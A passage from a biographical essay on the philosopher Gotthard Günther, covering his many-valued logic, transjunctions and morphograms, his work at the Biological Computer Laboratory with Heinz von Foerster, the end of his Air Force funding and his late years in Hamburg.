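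Whether his prediction about computers was wrong depends on what thinking means. He was wrong if it means learning, solving problems and giving sensible answers, because chatbots run on descendants of the machines he dismissed in *Startling Stories*. If it means having a self, no machine's achievements could have proved him wrong, which makes the claim much less interesting. Vogd and Harth have written a book on how his approach looks in the age of ChatGPT.

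### What people learn from the machine

Günther saw this work as a way for humans to understand themselves. He thought that people who look into themselves always favour their own inner life, and he blamed this for utopians' habit of deriving rules for everyone else from their own hearts. In his view, a machine that reproduces mental functions is equally familiar and foreign to everyone, so people can study it together. Trying to build one would also show which parts of the mind are common to everyone and which are private, because only the common parts can be built.

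He contrasted this with the homunculus, the little man whom alchemists hoped to grow in a flask. Nature would repeat its own work in the flask, and the alchemist would learn nothing by watching. The builder of an electronic brain has to put his own thinking into the machine and can recognise it there afterwards. Günther relied on the old principle that we understand only what we can make. But making something that performs a task mainly teaches us one way to perform it. A machine may solve a problem by a method that no human mind uses, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

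Most German writers on technology at the time were far gloomier. Alexander Mikhailovsky (2024) describes their warnings in an article on the book and the "new technocratic paradigm" in Germany. Friedrich Georg Jünger saw machines as a threat to the richness of nature, and Martin Heidegger connected technology with the end of philosophy. Günther Anders argued that people can no longer grasp the consequences of what they make. The public also widely debated automation, and Martina Hessler (2015) examines this debate in *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* ("The Replacement of the Human Being?") as one about the position of humans as well as about factories.

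An especially close comparison is with Gehlen, Günther's former employer. Gehlen (1957) published *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* ("The Soul in the Technological Age") in the same year, and its opening chapters cover topics from the replacement of the organic to automation. Günther had cited his point that only humans make tools for distant purposes in the 1952 afterword. But Gehlen saw technology as compensation for what the human body lacks, while Günther saw it as a way for people to express themselves and find out what they are. According to Kronthaler, Günther thought the old technology, rather than the human being, had become obsolete.

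This answers the fear that machines will take away what makes us human. It offers much less to someone who fears losing a job, and it hardly addresses Anders's worry, because Günther assumed that making things leads to understanding them, which Anders denied. Mikhailovsky sees the 1963 edition as a final break with this pessimism and a step towards the technocratic debates of the 1960s. By then Günther had added a long part on the Cold War, in which he treated Western idealism and Soviet materialism as two sides of the same outdated opposition.

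### The 1959 book

Günther presented the philosophical case for his logic in *Idee und Grundriß einer nicht-Aristotelischen Logik* ("Idea and Outline of a Non-Aristotelian Logic"), published by Felix Meiner in 1959. He argued that there is no "subject in general", the single thinker whom philosophers have in mind when they ask how thought relates to the world. He held that there are only many separate centres of thought, each of which is "I" to itself and "you" to all the others. The view he rejected treats the difference between you and me as a mere fact of experience, and implies that anyone who understands their own mind well enough understands every mind.

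He had given a compact version of the problem in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*. If the subject in general is the only member of its domain, then "all" and "some" mean the same thing there, because whatever holds of one member holds of every member. Such a domain cannot represent two people who disagree. But classical logic allows domains with many members, and logicians often reason about groups of people. Günther claimed that the people in the group then appear only as objects, while the person reasoning about them is still a single thinker outside the domain. That is a fair description of most philosophy since Descartes. It is less clear that changing the logic would solve the problem, especially since Günther accepted two-valued logic as fully valid for objects.

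The book's reception disappointed Günther. He had admitted in it that he still did not really understand Hegel, and he recalled a critic replying that he had no right to infer other people's limits from his own. He also complained that readers used the words "first volume" as an excuse to ignore the book, though nobody had treated Heidegger's unfinished *Being and Time* that way. But Hermann Schmitz devoted 22 pages to it in the *Philosophische Rundschau* in 1962, and Günther responded by counting him among the critics who did not know enough about cybernetic logic.

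The second volume, which was supposed to supply the technical part, never appeared, and Günther later thought this was for the best. In 1960 he met the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who made it possible for him to move to Illinois. There he began to rebuild the technical side of his logic from scratch.

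## Work at the Biological Computer Laboratory and return to Hamburg, 1961–1984

The Biological Computer Laboratory was a research group in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois in Urbana. Its director, the Austrian physicist Heinz von Foerster, funded it almost entirely with outside grants. Thirty or forty people worked there, many of them doctoral students. Much of cybernetics deals with feedback, as when a thermostat responds to a temperature it helped produce. Von Foerster was especially interested in cases where the system in the loop is an observer. He liked the phrase "observing systems" because it can mean either the act of observing systems or systems that observe.

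Von Foerster met Günther through Warren McCulloch. In a 1997 interview, von Foerster recalled that McCulloch phoned him at two in the morning to say he had met a man whom only von Foerster would understand. Günther had approached McCulloch after a lecture and asked what McCulloch called the best questions he had ever heard. Günther then spoke at the laboratory's Friday seminar, where the audience enjoyed his talk but understood none of it. Von Foerster had to persuade a dean of engineering, who asked how to spell "Hegel", before he could hire Günther.

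Some accounts date the appointment to 1960, perhaps because Günther met McCulloch that year. Albert Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, gives September 1961. Von Foerster recalled that Günther's income rose from one or two thousand dollars a year to 25,000, but he was speaking more than 35 years later and was unsure of the lower figure. Günther wrote in 1975 that he had chosen between two offers. When von Foerster heard this, he indignantly insisted that nobody else had offered Günther anything. Von Foerster may not have known about the other offer, since Günther had also lectured at another university.

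Von Foerster wanted a logic that could account for the observer. If Anna says that Paul is lying, a logician normally asks whether the accusation is true. Von Foerster was more interested in Anna, who makes the accusation and is responsible for it. Adding her to the sentence only makes her another object, a problem Günther had long seen in two-valued logic. Von Foerster already knew experts in many-valued logic, including Atwell Turquette at Illinois. He thought that Turquette used three values just as others used two, but that Günther understood the problem.

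### Rejecting a choice

Within half a year Günther was directing his own research programme. In 1962 he spoke at a conference on self-organising systems, and the proceedings include his long paper *Cybernetic Ontology and Transjunctional Operations*.

Günther started from a thought experiment by von Foerster, in which someone fills a box with cubes whose faces are magnets and shakes it. The shaking is random, yet the cubes stick together in an elaborate structure. Günther treated each cube as a two-valued system, with its north pole pointing either outward or inward. Shaking rearranges the cubes without changing any of them. Similarly, he wanted extra logical values to give whole true-or-false systems different places in a larger order, rather than fill the gap between true and false with probabilities. The cubes only illustrate this idea, since ordinary logic is enough to describe them.

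His main innovation was a new kind of operation. When two statements have different values, "and" and "or" each pick one of the two values on offer. Günther added operations that can decline both. He called the value they return a rejection value, and the operation a transjunction. In this example, 1 is true, 2 is false and 3 is the rejection value:

| p | q | p or q | p and q | transjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
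| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose p is "The kettle is boiling" and q is "The tea is ready". If the kettle is boiling but the tea is not ready, the second row applies and the transjunction gives 3. Günther took this value to mean that someone has stepped back from the choice between true and false.

A full three-valued table has nine rows, because p and q can also have the value 3. The same rule can cover all of them. If the two values differ, the result is the remaining one, so 1 and 3 give 2, while 2 and 3 give 1. No value is a rejection value by nature, since 1 is an option in a choice between 1 and 2 but the rejection value in a choice between 2 and 3.

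In von Foerster's less technical explanation, people who shout "Down with the king!" are still talking about the king, who may be grateful for the attention. To reject the choice between yes and no, they would have to stop talking about him.

He thought he had seen Günther's idea at work in Moscow, after Stalin had fallen from official favour. Behind Lenin's tomb he found a row of Russian commanders on columns, and one empty column. He concluded that the authorities had kept Stalin's column because without it nobody could see that they had said no to him. The example shows why a "no" needs a place, but it is not an example of rejection. The empty column is still an answer to the question of whether to honour Stalin, and removing the column would have removed that question as well.

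People do reject questions in this way. Someone who has never cheated at cards cannot properly answer yes or no to "Have you stopped cheating?" Two-valued logic can explain why, because the question assumes something false. Günther's transjunction makes the refusal part of the calculation rather than a comment on it. That may be useful, but it does not show that the refusal requires a third value.

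### Fifteen patterns

Because the same value could have different roles, Günther came to think values mattered less than the patterns they form. The column for "or" in the table is 1, 1, 1, 2, and the column for its negation is 2, 2, 2, 1. In both, the first three entries are the same and the last is different. Günther called such a pattern of sameness and difference a morphogram, and later called its empty places kenograms.

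A column of four entries has fifteen possible patterns:

| Different values used | Number of patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a a a a |
| 2 | 7 | a a a b ("or") |
| 3 | 6 | a b b c (the transjunction above) |
| 4 | 1 | a b c d |

With two different values, either one entry differs from the other three (four patterns) or the entries form two pairs (three patterns). With three values, exactly two entries match, which can happen in six ways. Two-valued logic can fill only the first 1 + 7 = 8 patterns, each in two ways, which accounts for its 16 operations. A third value adds six patterns and a fourth adds the last one.

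Günther concluded that classical logic is structurally incomplete. He argued that because it was designed to describe objects, the seven patterns it cannot fill must describe the subject. He assigned the transjunction above to the person, the pattern with four different values to self-awareness, and the other five to thoughts, because those five accept one of the offered values in one middle row and reject both in the other. He found the same idea in an Upanishad, an ancient Indian religious text, which describes the soul only as "not this, not that".

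The count is correct, but it does not prove either conclusion. Two-valued logic can build all of its operations from "and" and "not", so it can do everything it is meant to do. It cannot fill a pattern that needs three values, just as nobody can write "abc" using only two letters. The number fifteen also depends on combining two statements at a time. Three statements give a column of eight entries with 4,140 patterns, and two values can fill 128 of them. Günther could reply that the fifteen patterns always recur with two statements, because any larger table breaks up into four-row pieces, one for each pair of values.

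Günther more or less acknowledged that the link with subjectivity is a matter of definition. He proposed that when cyberneticists call a system's behaviour subjective, they should mean only that it has the structure of a transjunction. This definition is clear but very easy to satisfy. An engineer could build a small circuit that follows the table above, and few people would think the circuit had a point of view.

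The numbers 1, 7, 6 and 1 are Stirling numbers of the second kind, which count the ways to divide a set into a given number of groups. The English mathematician Alex Andrew computed tables of these numbers for Günther at the laboratory. Von Foerster thought the tables gave Günther a firm basis, because he could now say exactly how many patterns a larger system had.

Günther also relied on von Foerster. He came every morning before von Foerster could start his office work, called himself the bluebottle, and told von Foerster that he could write the calculus for him. Günther baffled his listeners at a New York conference about time, and some apparently thought that "kenogrammatics" was about dogs (*kyon* in Greek). The organisers asked von Foerster to explain. He wrote that one usually starts with an operation and works out its results, whereas Günther started with the results and asked which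 operation could have produced them.

### The ethical robot

In 1957 Günther had ruled out a machine with a self. By 1962 he thought that engineers might one day reproduce all the behaviour of a conscious being, but he called it "arrant nonsense" to say that such a computer was conscious. *Cognition and Volition*, which appeared in a short version in 1971 and in full in 1979, returns to the problem and takes up McCulloch's 1956 suggestion that engineers might design ethical robots. The idea was that a moral decision is a physical event with a much more complex structure, rather than the work of a supernatural soul.

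Günther argued that reason and will are one activity seen from two sides. A creature is knowing when its surroundings dictate what it registers, and willing when they leave matters open and it has to act. His example was Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two equally attractive bundles of hay and, according to a strict determinist, must starve. Günther agreed that both bundles are equally real for the donkey's knowledge, but for its will, the bundle it leaves alone is only a possibility. The surroundings offer a balanced choice, and the donkey supplies the order by starting to eat. This is a good description of the difference between knowing and choosing, but it does not explain how the donkey picks one bundle.

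Günther's view of freedom had improved since 1957, when he had looked for room for motives in the gaps left by subatomic physics. He now wrote that an act of will is as fully caused as an avalanche, but that its causes pass through the creature's picture of the world and take on a more complex form there. He credited Gehlen's *Theorie der Willensfreiheit* with the argument that freedom adds causes instead of removing them. This shows what he had learned from the book, which he praised in 1975 without going into detail.

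To connect knowing with willing, Günther introduced what he called the proemial relation, from the Greek for "prelude". In this relation, something that connects other things can itself become one of the things connected at a higher level. An atom, for example, connects smaller particles and is also part of a molecule. In a note, he credited Karl Heim with describing the relation in 1904.

In a funding proposal dated 31 July 1970, Günther had already described what a deciding machine should be able to do. Rudolf Kaehr's *Computation and Metaphysics* (2001) quotes the central passage. An ordinary computer chooses among options that its program sets out. Günther wanted one that could create its own options and reject "the total conceptual range" of a program while keeping some of its contents. If someone asked such a machine for the cheapest way to fell a forest, it could reject the treatment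 of the forest as timber but still use the data about the trees to plan a nature reserve.

Günther ended *Cognition and Volition* by saying that nobody could build a machine with the traits of subjectivity "for the time being", because nobody had a mathematical theory of subjectivity. He thus no longer ruled out such a machine permanently, but he did not say that it would also have an inner life.

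Such a machine probably doesn't need a new logic either. Chatbots run on two-valued circuits, and they can refuse requests and suggest alternatives. Günther would have asked whether the refusal was the machine's own or came from its makers, which is a fair question but applies to a three-valued machine too.

### Can there be a calculus of history?

Lorenz admires much of Günther's work but thinks its central hope was impossible to fulfil. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps for solving a problem, and Lorenz argues that someone must identify and analyse the problem before writing one. He therefore considers it a contradiction to look for an algorithm for a problem we cannot yet think of. He sees evidence for this in Günther's decades of tinkering with one draft calculus after another.

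This claim is too strong if it means that programs can solve only the particular problems their authors had in mind. A general search method can find answers to questions its author never considered. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an answer, and Günther did not explain how a calculus could do that by itself.

Lorenz's other objection concerns history. In his late work Günther increasingly hoped to calculate the course of culture, perhaps for thousands of years ahead, and he left a manuscript called "Der Weltgeist rechnet – seit Pythagoras" ("The World Spirit Has Been Calculating Since Pythagoras"). Lorenz replies that if such a calculation were possible, later generations could never experience anything new, and people would merely carry out a process without being responsible for what they did. Günther had an answer about responsibility, since he thought an action could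 be both fully caused and free. He had no good answer about novelty, although he had published an essay on "the historical category of the new" in 1970.

Von Foerster and Kaehr offer a partial defence, though neither was replying to Lorenz's book. Asked whether Günther had broken out of the old framework, von Foerster said he absolutely had, but added that the essential step was the idea of rejection, which was not a recipe for calculating. He admitted that he had never been able to use Günther's formal apparatus in his own work. This defence keeps the idea but gives up much of the calculus, a concession Günther would not have accepted.

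Kaehr, a logician who continued Günther's work, defends the more ambitious programme. The 1970 proposal he quotes bears directly on Lorenz's first objection, because a machine that rejects its program's whole framework would no longer be tied to the problem it was given. The passage describes what the machine should do but not how to build it. Kaehr also reports that the Moscow logician Alexander Zinovyev severely criticised Günther's many-valued system, and that Günther had to respond.

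### The end of the funding

Günther's main supporter in the American government was Rowena Swanson of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which paid for papers he wrote on Hegel. According to von Foerster, she continued to fund Günther after he reached the normal retirement age, and the university adjusted its rules to keep the money.

The Air Force then dissolved the directorate where Swanson worked, and she and her colleague Harold Wooster lost their jobs. On 21 August 1970, three weeks after the date on Günther's proposal for the deciding machine, the head of the engineering department told him that the Air Force would not support his latest application.

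Stuart Umpleby, a cybernetician who knew the laboratory well, blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a clear military purpose. Opponents of the Vietnam War supported it, but as Müller points out, it hurt basic research that had little to do with the war. The National Science Foundation and other agencies were supposed to take over such projects, but according to Umpleby they had nobody who knew the work in cybernetics. Müller puts more weight on the changes at the Air Force office, which affected Günther immediately. The two explanations are compatible, since the law would also have made it hard to find another military sponsor.

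Von Foerster wrote to Günther in July 1970 that he was in Washington almost every second week, looking for any source of funding still open to them. By August 1972 he was paying the laboratory's one remaining assistant with his own money. The laboratory closed in 1976.

### Hamburg

Günther had been trying for years to return to a German university, with help from Schelsky and Weizsäcker. He could have joined the research department of the Western Electric Company, but he saw himself as a philosopher and worried that engineers would take over his logic for their own purposes. As a victim of Nazi persecution, he might have obtained a university post through the compensation scheme, but he did not want the state to impose him on a faculty that had not chosen him.

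Günther was in Hamburg by June 1970 and taught there regularly, and in 1972 the university made him an emeritus professor. But his letters show that he would have liked to return to the laboratory, and in May 1973 von Foerster's wife, Mai, was still advising the Günthers to look at the situation in Urbana before taking any decisive step.

In Hamburg he worked on what he called a negative language. Two-valued logic can only swap true and false and then swap them back. With three values there are two basic swaps, one between 1 and 2 and one between 2 and 3. Applied in turn to the order 1-2-3, they give:

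123 → 213 → 312 → 321 → 231 → 132 → 123

This route passes through all six possible orders before it returns. There are also two ways to reach 321, depending on which swap comes first. Günther saw such routes as expressions in a language that does not name objects. He developed the idea in "Identität, Gegenidentität und Negativsprache" ("Identity, Counter-Identity and Negative Language"), which Kaehr traces to a lecture in Belgrade. A route records a process as well as its result, but Günther still had to explain what a particular route means, and he could not do that by counting the routes.

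Günther had hoped above all for a response from Hegel scholars, but most of them concentrated on interpreting the texts and kept their distance from him. He complained bitterly about West German philosophers in a letter to Manfred Buhr, a philosopher in East Germany. Kaehr recalls that East German ideologists saw Günther as a Western idealist, while West German philosophers took him for a dialectical materialist. The New Left ignored him, partly because of the Air Force money. He lectured at the Academy of Sciences in East Berlin, and at the border crossing he once described himself to Kaehr as a "hyena of the Pentagon". Kaehr was not sure whether this was Günther's own joke or something the East Germans had called him.

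His isolation probably contributed to his break with von Foerster, who had flown to Germany to give a lecture and left without contacting him. Von Foerster remembered receiving a furious letter that called this pure betrayal. He wrote back to explain how little time he had had, and never heard from the Günthers again. Günther mentions him only once, in passing, in the 1975 essay. This hurt von Foerster, and he was relieved when Lorenz suggested in 1997 that the quarrel had more to do with Günther's disappointment in Germany than with anything von Foerster had done.

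Günther got on much better with students, including the radicals of those years, who according to von Foerster felt at home in his classes. Kaehr wrote a technical appendix for the 1978 edition of *Idee und Grundriß*, and between 1976 and 1980 Felix Meiner published most of Günther's essays in three volumes. Günther died in Hamburg on 29 November 1984. His wife gave his papers to the Berlin State Library, and a former student, Bernhard Mitterauer, took his working library to the University of Salzburg. A group of sociologists, mathematicians and others later published an introduction to his theory under the pseudonym Kurt Klagenfurt.
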